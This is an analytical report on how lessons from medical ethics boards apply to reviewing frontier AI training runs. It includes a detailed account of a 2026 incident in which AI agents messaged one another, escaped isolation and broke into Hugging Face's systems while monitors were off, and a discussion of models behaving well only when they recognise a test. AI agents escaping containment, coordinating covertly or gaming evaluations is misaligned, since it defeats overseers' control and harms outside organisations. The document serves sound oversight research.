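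Even an accurate board will raise far more false alarms than correct ones, because gravely dangerous proposals are rare. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5 proposals in 1,000 are gravely dangerous, and that a board flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It would flag 4 gravely dangerous proposals and about 100 others.

| | Gravely dangerous | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 99.5 | 103.5 |
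| Not flagged | 1 | 895.5 | 896.5 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

The board catches four of the five gravely dangerous proposals, but those four are only roughly 4% of the about 104 proposals it flags. A researcher whose study the board flags can therefore truthfully say that the board is almost certainly wrong about it.

Catching more of the dangerous proposals would hardly change the share of the board's flags that are correct. If the board flagged all five, that share would be 4.8%. If it still flagged only four but raised false alarms about 1% of acceptable proposals instead of 10%, the share would be 29%. So when boards stop objecting to allergy tests and surveys, researchers also have more reason to take their remaining objections seriously.

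If a second, independent reviewer with the same accuracy could clear flagged proposals, the false alarms would fall from about 100 to 10. But that reviewer would also clear, on average, 0.8 of the 4 dangerous proposals that had been flagged, so the process as a whole would catch 3.2 of the original 5. Whether the second review is worthwhile depends on what a flag leads to. 100 false alarms are a small burden if a specialist only spends an afternoon on each protocol, but a very large one if each flagged proposal is refused.

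Boards also have little experience to learn from because dangerous studies are rare, just as an AI company has only a handful of large runs to learn from. At these rates, a board that reviews 100 proposals a year sees a gravely dangerous one every two years on average. Even a board that never caught a dangerous study would have a 37% chance of going two years without approving one.

### Does review make research safer overall?

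Nobody has measured whether boards catch the studies that go on to hurt people. Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 studies of American boards in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*. The studies documented inconsistency and inefficiency, but none established how well boards protect research participants. In 2023, GAO was still calling for action to "examine effectiveness" in the subtitle of its report on the boards. Klitzman says in IRB Advisor that there is no evidence that any boards do a poor job, but also no data on how they make their decisions.

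It is hard to measure whether boards prevent harm, mainly because there are no similar unreviewed trials to compare with reviewed ones. The rules require review for nearly all the research that interests regulators. An experiment that assigned some trials to review and others to none would need to be very large. If review cut the share of trials that cause grave harm from 5 in 1,000 to 2.5 in 1,000, researchers would need about 9,400 trials in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need permission to run one group without review.

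Comparing research before and after the 1974 law doesn't show whether boards prevented abuses, because much else changed over the same decades. Drug regulators asked for more animal data, injured participants could sue, and the Tuskegee scandal changed what doctors considered acceptable. These changes could have reduced abuses even if boards contributed nothing.

The best argument for the boards is that they may do most of their good before anyone submits a protocol. Suppose researchers think of 20 dangerous studies and drop 15 because they expect a refusal. The board sees the other five and catches four. Its records would show only four of the 19 dangerous studies it prevented. In principle, a board could be highly effective without ever refusing a study.

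Boards plausibly deter plainly abusive research. It is hard to imagine a researcher today asking a board to approve leaving hundreds of men with syphilis untreated. But there is little direct evidence of how large the effect is, since studies that researchers abandon before applying leave no record. Fear of refusal can also make researchers abandon useful studies of trauma or of children. Boards also deter less when applicants can use a more lenient one, and at least six companies were interested in the board whose office was a mailbox.

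Deterrence works only against dangers that researchers recognise. Togias did not know about the papers from the 1950s, and TeGenero trusted its monkey data. Both submitted their plans for review because they thought the studies were safe, which left the reviewers to find the dangers.

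## How far does the comparison with AI training runs hold?

Ethics boards developed to review research in which a doctor gives a treatment to a patient who can refuse it. Some lessons from their record depend on that setting, but the rest would apply to almost any committee that has to rely on information from the people proposing a risky project when deciding whether to approve it.

### What both kinds of reviewer face

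The engineers who built a training environment know its weak points better than any reviewer and want the run to start, just as a drug company knows its compound better than any ethics board and wants the trial to start. Reviewers can be misled even if nobody lies, because people who hope for approval tend to stop looking for problems sooner. The gap in knowledge may be wider at an AI company. A hospital's board can call a kidney specialist elsewhere, but the applicants may be the only people who understand an unreleased model.

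Boards also judge most research from documents, and they can't repeat a dose on a patient to check whether the report was accurate. Reviewers of AI training runs can load a checkpoint, rerun a test and attack the training environment themselves, but they lose this advantage if they only read the safety case.

Risk changes after approval in both fields, but for different reasons. In the Rennes trial, the drug stayed the same and someone decided to raise the dose, whereas a model keeps changing during a training run without anyone deciding on each change. Reviewers therefore need scheduled checks even when the engineers follow the plan exactly.

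Grave harm is rare in drug trials, and it has been rare in training runs so far. That may not last, since each generation of models can do more than the one before. The invented board that caught 80% of dangerous proposals and wrongly flagged 10% of the others was right in only about 4% of its flags. If 1 proposal in 10 were dangerous, instead of 5 in 1,000, the share would be

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 47%.

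If a company had learned from years of false alarms to dismiss objections, it would be dismissing them just as they became worth hearing.

### Harm to people outside the experiment

A patient in a trial can read the consent form and decline, and may benefit from the treatment. If a model breaks out of its training environment and disables a hospital's computers, the hospital's patients will have had no chance to refuse the risk.

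American rules contain little about people in that position. The Common Rule's criteria for approval mention risks only to "subjects". Under these criteria, boards should also not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), from a committee that advises the US health secretary, explains which harms a board should consider. If researchers study aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders, publishing the results could stigmatise such families. A board should consider that harm because the research causes it directly. The government might also later use the results to push the families into boot-camp programmes, but a board should leave that aside because it is speculative and depends on other people's later choices. Excluding such effects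 also stops members from blocking a study because they dislike the policies it might support.

The exclusion covers only harm from applying the knowledge gained in the research. A model that escaped during training would cause harm through the experiment itself, so the clause wouldn't stop a board from considering that danger. The reason boards don't review training runs is that the runs usually have no human subjects. The clause would matter more for the risk that a criminal uses a published training method two years later.

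SACHRP wants boards to consider serious, direct risks to outsiders even though the rules don't mention them, and reports that many already do. It notes that the US government compensated 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren of men in the Tuskegee study, relatives who had probably caught syphilis as a result of the study. It advises boards to ask how likely, severe and foreseeable a harm is, and how directly the research causes it.

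Foreseeability is the criterion that causes problems for AI. SACHRP considers a harm unforeseeable if it has never occurred and earlier studies give no ordinary means of predicting it, even if it later turns out to be common. That is reasonable for a hospital board, which can't investigate every conceivable accident. But reviewers of a frontier training run who used this standard would leave out many of the dangers that make the run worth reviewing.

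Simply telling researchers to think about wider harm doesn't achieve much either. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes a British experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to list the environmental, health and social risks of their projects when they applied for funding. Most listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews, these applicants said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who considered risks more broadly had brought in specialists from other fields. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review is based partly on the same idea.

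### Facebook, Linux and Reddit

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users without telling them. Some saw fewer cheerful posts and others saw fewer gloomy ones, and the researchers measured whether the users' own posts changed in mood. Researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published the results in 2014.

Cornell said its board had decided no review was necessary because Facebook had run the experiment and Cornell's researcher had seen only results, not any individual's data. Facebook was a private company using its own money, so the Common Rule did not bind it. Each partner had a legal reason to skip the board, so no university board weighed the risk to the users. Prunkl and colleagues note that public pressure then led the journal to attach an expression of concern to the article.

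The next case involved Linux, an operating system that much of the internet runs on. Two researchers at the University of Minnesota wanted to show that an attacker could slip security holes into its core by disguising them as small repairs. They used anonymous email addresses to send Linux's developers several patches, three of which contained bugs. The developers accepted none of the three, though not necessarily because they had spotted the bugs.

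IEEE S&P (2021), a leading computer security conference, later published its own account of what went wrong. Its reviewers had placed the researchers' paper in the top 5% of submissions. One reviewer briefly raised a possible ethical concern, but the others did not take it up. The researchers announced the paper in November 2020, and the conference sent them to their university's ethics board only after people objected. The board ruled that the study was not research on human subjects and so lay outside its jurisdiction, and the conference kept the paper.

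The dispute resumed in April 2021, when Linux's developers banned the University of Minnesota from contributing. The university's computer science department suspended the work and promised to investigate how the method had been approved (*Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research*, 2021). The conference's full committee now read the board's paperwork and found that the researchers had told the board too little about the experiment. It also concluded that they could have learned at least as much, with far less potential for harm, by testing on a simulated software project. The researchers withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it.

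Whether the Linux developers were human subjects is debatable, and the conference committee could not agree. A security hole would have harmed Linux's users most, and they were not subjects on any reading. The board's ruling did not address whether the experiment was safe for them, but the conference had treated it as clearance. Pater, Fiesler and Zimmer, in *No Humans Here*, observe that many research communities similarly rely on boards' determinations for work that falls outside research on human subjects. An AI company could make the same mistake if its staff took "below the threshold for review" to mean "safe".

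Unlike the American boards, the University of Zurich's ethics committee foresaw the problem. In April 2024 it examined a plan to post AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed use of AI. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to the university's statement in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

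The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow it. Over four months, their software posted 1,783 comments, by The Decoder's count, from accounts that posed as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor, among others. The researchers told the forum's moderators only afterwards, and said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible.

The researchers had also changed the experiment. The committee had considered a version that used arguments appealing to people's values. The moderators' public complaint, CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, reports that the researchers switched to arguments tailored to each person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second AI model had inferred from the person's old posts. They did not go back to the committee before making the change, and this unreviewed approach produced the most persuasive comments.

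When the moderators complained, the committee formally warned the lead researcher but said that it could not stop publication and that the risks, "e.g. trauma", were minimal. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell laboratory, described a different harm. The forum works only if people trust that they are arguing with other people, and the study damaged that trust for everyone who uses it. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports the university's statement that the lead researcher had left before starting the study. The university also said that responsibility lay with the researchers, who eventually chose not to publish.

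The three cases call for different changes to the rules. Facebook's experiment would have gone before a board if the rules had covered private companies. A rule covering people outside the study would have given Minnesota's board a reason to ask about Linux's users. Neither change would have made much difference in Zurich, where the solution was to give the committee the power to refuse a study and to require researchers to return to it when they changed their plan.

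Computer security conferences responded by reviewing ethics themselves. IEEE S&P created an ethics committee that can reject a paper even if a university board has approved the research. The risk of rejection may deter some researchers, but the review comes after the experiment is over. It can also turn into paperwork. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues report in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that when another conference, USENIX Security, made an ethics section compulsory for 2025, it rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. Several of the 20 researchers they interviewed warned that too many rules would lead people to have a language model write the section.

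### Committees built to protect outsiders

Biologists have had to think about bystanders since the 1970s. In 1974 a group of prominent scientists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Institutions that do such work now have biosafety committees, which mainly ask whether the laboratory can contain what it handles. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, counted 1,362 registered committees. Each needs at least five members, two of them from outside the institution.

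Guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, sort experiments into six levels. A laboratory can buy genetically modified mice without review. To clone a toxin that kills half the animals tested at a dose below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, it needs its committee's approval and a federal check on containment. Giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors rely on to control it requires approval from the NIH director. Two committees could still disagree about a case, but a lethal dose is a much more precise test than "minimal risk".

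Jordan, a public administration scholar then at Virginia Tech, proposed AI review committees on this model. Each institution would have a local committee with at least seven human members, including AI experts and someone from outside. A federal committee would examine the riskiest projects, and a public register would list them all. Projects would fall into four risk groups:

- Group 1 poses no threat to people's welfare or ability to make decisions, such as software that adjusts a game to its player.
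- Group 2 could do limited harm if nobody takes precautions, such as diagnostic software that erodes doctors' own skill.
- Group 3 could interfere significantly with people's welfare or sense of self, such as a machine that forms emotional bonds.
- Group 4 could do irreparable harm with no remedy in sight, such as a superintelligent system that copies itself beyond human control.

The committees are a better idea than the categories. Jordan's categories mostly describe what a finished system is for or what it might do to its users, but a single frontier model can both help a doctor with a diagnosis and find a way into the hospital's network. A deeper difficulty is that a training run creates the thing that needs classifying, whereas a biologist usually knows which organism an experiment will use and can look up its risk group beforehand. A company could give a run a provisional category based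 on earlier models and revise it at each checkpoint, but it could not settle the category at the start.

A separate proposal is to review experiments for the sake of the AI models themselves, in case they can suffer or in case fair treatment makes future models more willing to cooperate with people. Reviewers might ask whether a model may refuse an experiment, which is a different question from whether the experiment endangers anyone else.

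The closest biological parallel to a frontier run is an experiment that might make a dangerous virus spread more easily or kill more people, because in both cases the researchers may create something whose properties nobody knows. In 2017 the US health department began requiring a special review before it would fund such experiments. The review committee examined three projects in its first five years. The funding agency decided which proposals to refer, so the low number could mean that these experiments are rare or that the agency failed to refer some of them. Outsiders would face the same uncertainty if a company's panel reviewed three runs in five years.

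This kind of oversight has also been fragile. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month an executive order suspended federal funding for the most dangerous experiments and told officials to write a replacement. Both policies worked mainly through conditions on federal funding, an approach that would give the government little control over a privately funded training run.

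### Precedents, rivals and tests that mislead

A board that reviews a new blood-pressure drug can look at dozens of earlier drugs. An AI company can look at its previous models, which were weaker, and at small versions of the new one. Tests on small models can mislead, as tests on monkeys did before the London trial. A small model may lack the ability that makes the large one dangerous, so safe results are reassuring only about dangers that a small model can show.

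Drug trials also face competitive pressure. Biotrial cited its tight schedule when it declined to show the Rennes committee the later information sheets. But a drug company does not help patients by approving a bad trial before its rivals do, whereas an AI company's managers may sincerely believe that if they pause, a less careful developer will take the lead. This gives them a moral argument for approval as well as a commercial one. Their reviewers can hardly check that argument, because the rival's plans and safeguards are secret. Jordan points out that drug companies list their trials on public registers while keeping proprietary information protected, so secrecy need not be total. But AI companies have a better excuse than most for withholding details, since openly describing a weakness in their containment would also help an attacker.

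The largest difference lies in the evidence. Medical trials can be biased, but a drug can't detect that it is being tested, so boards have never had to ask whether a treatment was behaving well for that reason. A model may recognise a test, just as people often realise that they are in an experiment, which is why the Zurich researchers hid theirs. For example, a model might misbehave in 1% of the tasks that it takes for real work, never misbehave when it recognises a test, and recognise 90% of the tests. The results would then show a misbehaviour rate of about 0.1%, and running more tests would only make the reviewers more certain of the wrong number.

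### Which findings carry over

The lessons about how committees behave transfer best because they depend little on medicine. Nobody has measured this behavior in panels that review training runs, so "strongly" in the table means that the same cause is present in both settings.

| Finding about ethics boards | Does it transfer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who accept a description of the evidence can miss false claims | Strongly | Applicants know more than reviewers and want approval |
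| Attention drifts towards paperwork | Strongly | A document is easier to check than a hazard |
| Different boards sort the same study differently | Strongly | Vague risk categories leave room for disagreement in any field |
| Warnings after approval go unheeded without a clear stopping rule | Strongly | The model changes throughout the run |
| Most objections are false alarms | Weakly | Dangerous runs may become more common |
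| Approval can take months | Weakly | A company has few large runs and no need for a queue |
| Past decisions guide new ones | Weakly | Each frontier run has few close precedents |
| Fear of refusal deters dangerous proposals | Weakly | Deterrence depends on whether the panel can really refuse |
| Consent gives people at risk a way out | Not at all | Nobody asks the outsiders |
| Benefit to participants can justify their risk | Not at all | Many possible victims have no part in the experiment |

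Medicine has one partial substitute for consent. Before a trial on patients too badly injured to agree, researchers must consult the community, which for a trauma trial means the people who live near the participating hospitals. For a frontier model, the community could be anyone whose bank, hospital or power company relies on software.

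## How do AI companies review training runs now, and what has gone wrong?

Companies don't need outside approval to start a frontier training run. Each company writes the rules for reviewing its own runs, and the few laws that apply deal mostly with the release of models. Most of what outsiders know about these reviews concerns OpenAI, which published a great deal after its models broke into another company's computers in July 2026. Its record may look worse than its rivals' partly because it has disclosed more.

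### A training run under OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, contains guidelines for reinforcement learning runs on the company's most capable models. OpenAI argues that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any such run continues. For now, it only aspires to make this documentation a full safety case. It acknowledges that arguing as rigorously as the aviation and nuclear industries do will be difficult, because each jump in a model's abilities brings new complexity.

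It is also unusual to ask for a safety case before a training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as arguments about deploying a system, but a team planning a training run has to argue about a model that does not exist yet.

A Chinese news article, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the steps in detail:

1. The team behind the run writes the safety document. It has to explain how the training discourages misbehaviour, how the company contains the model and how it monitors what the model does.
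2. A colleague writes a dissent report, which looks for gaps in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team must respond to it.
3. Senior leaders review the document. They include the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, every urgent safety alert has a deadline. If nobody acknowledges the alert in time, the affected training job pauses automatically.
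5. If staff find a problem that could undermine the safety document, such as a new security hole, they must immediately start a prepared plan for pausing all the related jobs.
6. After a serious incident, researchers run experiments to find the cause. OpenAI then publishes the findings, and it tells any outsiders affected as soon as possible.

The leaders in charge of a run are also responsible for its safety document and for the response to any incident, and both count in their performance reviews. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) describes a further requirement for cases where a company uses one model to write training data for another or to score its answers. If the first model turns out to be misaligned, staff should be able to trace everything it affected and undo the damage. This requirement has no close equivalent in a drug trial.

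The veto is stricter than the rule on an ethics board, where a majority can approve a study over one member's objection. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of recognising a dangerous run. A majority would stop it half the time, but at least one of the three would object with probability

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

The extra protection also leads to more false refusals. If each of the three reviewers independently objects to 5% of sound runs, letting any one of them veto a run stops about 14% of sound runs, while requiring a majority would stop fewer than 1%. The higher rate is reasonable if the worst outcome is catastrophic. But the reviewers, like ethics boards that read the same protocol, are unlikely to be independent, and one of them may be responsible for the research that the run serves. If they all believe a false description of the containment, three vetoes provide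 little more protection than one.

Holding managers responsible for incidents in their performance reviews could encourage them to prepare runs carefully, but it could also encourage them to call an incident minor when one occurs. The guidelines limit this somewhat by requiring tamper-proof records of what models do in training, testing and internal use, which staff can ask to see during an investigation.

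OpenAI was putting these guidelines into practice when it published them, and expected to revise them over the following weeks.

### Who can stop a run?

Two other bodies oversee safety at OpenAI. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's main policy on catastrophic risks, the internal Safety Advisory Group decides which threats to consider, whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

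The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a model's release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the company's restructuring. Under the company's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, directors who make safety decisions must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said that nobody had resisted.

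An ethics board whose members could say the same would seem fairly effective, but these delays concerned releases. For training runs, the guidelines give the committee access to the safety document and give auditors enough access to check it. They don't describe a point at which the committee must approve a run in advance, so if the document were alarming, the committee would still have to decide whether to step in.

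The committee also has few people to read the material it reviews. Not For Private Gain points out that the committee consists of part-time board members, and found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the company's board. On the public evidence, even the volunteers who approved the Rennes drug trial had more staff support. OpenAI may provide help that it has not announced.

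According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI said in November that a model now passes through three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. Before moving to the next stage, the model and its safeguards both need a safety review. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board's committee oversees them.

During the research stage, OpenAI relies on isolation because it does not yet trust a model's training to make it behave. It cuts training off from the internet and monitors everything its frontier models write. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system alerts security staff and stops the job. OpenAI gives three reasons for this strictness. First, the models have not finished their safety training. Second, researchers sometimes use them in unusually large groups, as when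 10,000 agents worked on a mathematical problem. Third, a model takes an enormous number of actions during training that no person looks at.

The risk changes sharply when the model moves from research to staff use, because staff take it out of isolation and it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before this step, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. The decision to allow staff use looks more like an ethics board's than any other in the system, because the reviewers have test results and a finished or nearly finished model, and they decide whether to expose people to it.

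In August 2026 OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Spreading the work across groups could bring it closer to the people who train models, but it could also leave nobody whose main job is to object.

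### What the laws and the other companies' policies cover

OpenAI has two safety frameworks, and the stronger one is harder to enforce. The Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, covers models that only staff use. It calls for stopping further development if a model reaches a "critical" level of ability in biology and chemistry, cyber operations or AI research. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 explains how the company meets its legal duties, and mainly covers models it has released. OpenAI (2026) called the older framework the foundation of its approach and said it goes beyond what the law requires. Not For Private Gain calls the newer one "watered-down". California can penalise a company for breaking the framework it publishes under state law, which for OpenAI is the newer one.

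That state law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI's legal framework defines the harms covered as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, report serious safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. The law does not require them to get permission for a training run, or even for a release.

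The European Union's code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, applies earlier in development. Companies that sign it agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing the model only if those risks are acceptable. They send their main report to the EU's AI Office around the time of release. OpenAI has agreed to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning. If the remaining risk is too high, it will not deploy the model without further safeguards. These are good things for a reviewer to ask about, but a company could answer all of these questions after the training run had ended.

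Anthropic and Google DeepMind base their policies on thresholds of dangerous ability. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, replacing its promise to stop regardless of what rivals did with regular public risk reports and a published plan for improving safety. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached a threshold. It extends that review to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

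| Rules | Training | Use by staff | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's guidelines, September 2026 | Safety document, dissent report and vetoes | Records of what models do | Not covered |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Stop at the "critical" level | Covered | Covered |
| OpenAI's legal framework | Limited | Covered in some cases | Covered |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause | Public risk reports | Public risk reports |
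| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Tests for dangerous abilities | Safety case for some large deployments | Safety case past a threshold |
| California's law | No approval needed | Summaries sent to the state | Published report |
| EU code of practice | Risk assessments during development | Partly covered | Report to the AI Office |

The rules are most demanding at release, as they were when companies mainly worried about what customers would do with a model. But a model can escape during a test, before the release requirements apply.

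### Three disputes over releases

The oldest reported failure dates from late 2022. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases of their most capable models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without this approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model, but later acknowledged that a small test had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. A press investigation summarised by gentic.news has since repeated the claim and described a separate dispute over whether a GPT-4 feature had internal approval.

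The board had the authority to refuse the test, but the test began without its approval. Microsoft's managers could have stopped it by asking for the approval. OpenAI, if it knew about the plan, could have withheld the model until the board had signed. Hospitals often have a simple version of this safeguard, since the pharmacy that holds an experimental drug can check that the trial has approval before releasing the drug.

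The second dispute was over whether a model needed the board's review. In 2023 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal, the chief executive, Sam Altman, told the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that the legal department had said the joint board did not need to review the model. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that impression.

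A misunderstanding could explain this as well as deception could. Either way, review rules need to be clear about new versions of approved models. GPT-4 Turbo was similar enough to GPT-4, and different enough from it, that people could disagree about whether the earlier review covered it. The claim didn't settle the matter because Murati checked it, but a written decision from the board would have been a stronger safeguard than relying on one executive to check.

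In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI did review an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, before releasing it. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It had done well in the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it had to weigh their impression against the favourable results. The company released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

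In an explanation published in May 2025, OpenAI called the release the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good. That promise seems right, although the testers' doubts look more decisive now than they could have at the time. OpenAI has not said how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine.

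All of these disputes were about giving users access to a model. They show weaknesses in company review, but little about how a company decides whether to continue training.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 incident happened entirely during the research stage. OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The main one was a research model it never intended to release. The agents, copies of a model working on separate tasks, were supposed to be isolated from the internet and usually from each other. They got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently looking for solutions to their test.

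OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* together show how many chances the company had to intervene.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in training began to leave one another messages | No known response |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission, and an internal team saw some of this | The leaders who handled the July response did not learn its significance |
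| 27 June | An alert led staff to a cyber test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service | Staff took the service offline and blocked the routes they had found |
| 7 July | – | Staff restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet by a new route | No known response |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | No known response |
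| 19–20 July | A security alert led staff to the agents | Staff began to stop the tests and told Hugging Face |

The company took 68 days from the first message to the alert that exposed the attack. Hugging Face had already announced a break-in on 16 July.

OpenAI has not described any safety case for this test, or any formal review of whether to run it. Staff relied on the isolation and deliberately removed some safeguards, as testers of dangerous abilities often do. In a passage that Not For Private Gain quotes, the company also admitted that the monitors that read a model's written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". This was harder to defend than removing the safeguards. A monitor can watch a model without making it refuse, so the test probably did not need this gap. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have identified the behaviour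 as unsafe.

A reviewer could also have asked what the agents would do when they were stuck. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in messages to one another. OpenAI concluded that the agents rarely gave up, and that some took greater risks the longer they tried. Nobody could have predicted the attack on Hugging Face from the list of tasks, but a dissent report is meant to raise questions such as what happens if a task is impossible.

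Some of the warnings are clearer in hindsight. The message of 12 May was one note from one agent in a vast amount of training activity, and few reviewers would have stopped a run over it. The decision on 27 June is much harder to excuse. By then the responders had traced the alert to agents that were using an internal service to exchange messages and move through the network. This showed that the isolation had failed, whether or not the responders could foresee an attack on another company. A rule that any unauthorised network access stops the test would have required them to stop it.

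The restart on 7 July was the other major missed chance. Staff had fixed the holes they knew about, but the agents had found those holes by searching persistently and were about to return to similar tasks. The restart was therefore safe only if the agents did not find another hole, and they found one within a day. The leaders in charge did not yet understand the messages between agents, although responders in another part of the company had identified them eight days before the July response began.

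The on-call responders, the late-May observers and the leaders who approved the restart could all have stopped the tests or asked someone who could. It is less clear what the board's committee could have done. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) in July that the committee was overseeing the company's investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier isolation failures.

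Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized the technical report as saying that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts part of this and says that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. One employee said that related incidents had "been happening for a while". Staff may have come to assume that escapes were "safe anyway", just as the people who worked on the Nimrod's safety case assumed the aircraft was.

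According to Not For Private Gain, models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after staff accidentally left the models in environments that were not isolated. The group considers OpenAI's incident the most serious.

### A fast alarm and a slow stop

By September, OpenAI's monitoring had improved a great deal. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to a chatbot outside the company. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began investigating three minutes later. The job stopped after about two and a half hours.

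In two months, OpenAI had cut the time it took to detect an escape from weeks to minutes. But the job did not end until more than two hours after the human check began. The company has not explained in detail what took so long. Staff may have needed to work out what the agent had done, find someone with the authority to stop the job, or find a way to stop it cleanly.

The guidelines OpenAI published eight days later include an automatic pause, but it might not have helped. The pause takes effect when nobody acknowledges an urgent alert by the deadline, and in this case somebody responded within minutes. It does not cover a responder who acknowledges the alert and then spends two hours deciding.

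OpenAI's later changes address this gap more directly. The system now stops a job when it detects that a model has reached the internet, without waiting for a person to decide. Staff also have a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher who wrote the program didn't include a way to stop it. If both had worked in September, the agent would have had about 16 minutes outside instead of 150. Almost all of that improvement comes from automating the decision to stop, because a 35-second control saves little time if people take two hours to decide to use it.

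An automatic stop will sometimes halt a harmless job, which is acceptable if engineers can resume from a recent checkpoint. Such mistakes are easier to accept for this trigger than for most, because whether a model has reached the internet is a question of fact, while whether its behaviour seems suspicious is a matter of judgement.

### The pauses and the restart

OpenAI slowed or stopped its training several times in 2026. After the July incident, it locked away the weights of the research model responsible and delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs. In August it disclosed the two-week pause, while its largest planned run was still on hold. It paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, while staff looked for the cause of the latest escape and blocked it in two independent layers.

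These pauses cost money and time, and OpenAI made them without waiting for a regulator's order. They are evidence that a company under commercial pressure will sometimes stop. At least one was partly a precaution, because OpenAI was worried about the abilities of Astra, its next major model, as well as about the July incident. Pausing because a model is becoming dangerous is closer to what an advance review should produce than pausing after one has already broken out.

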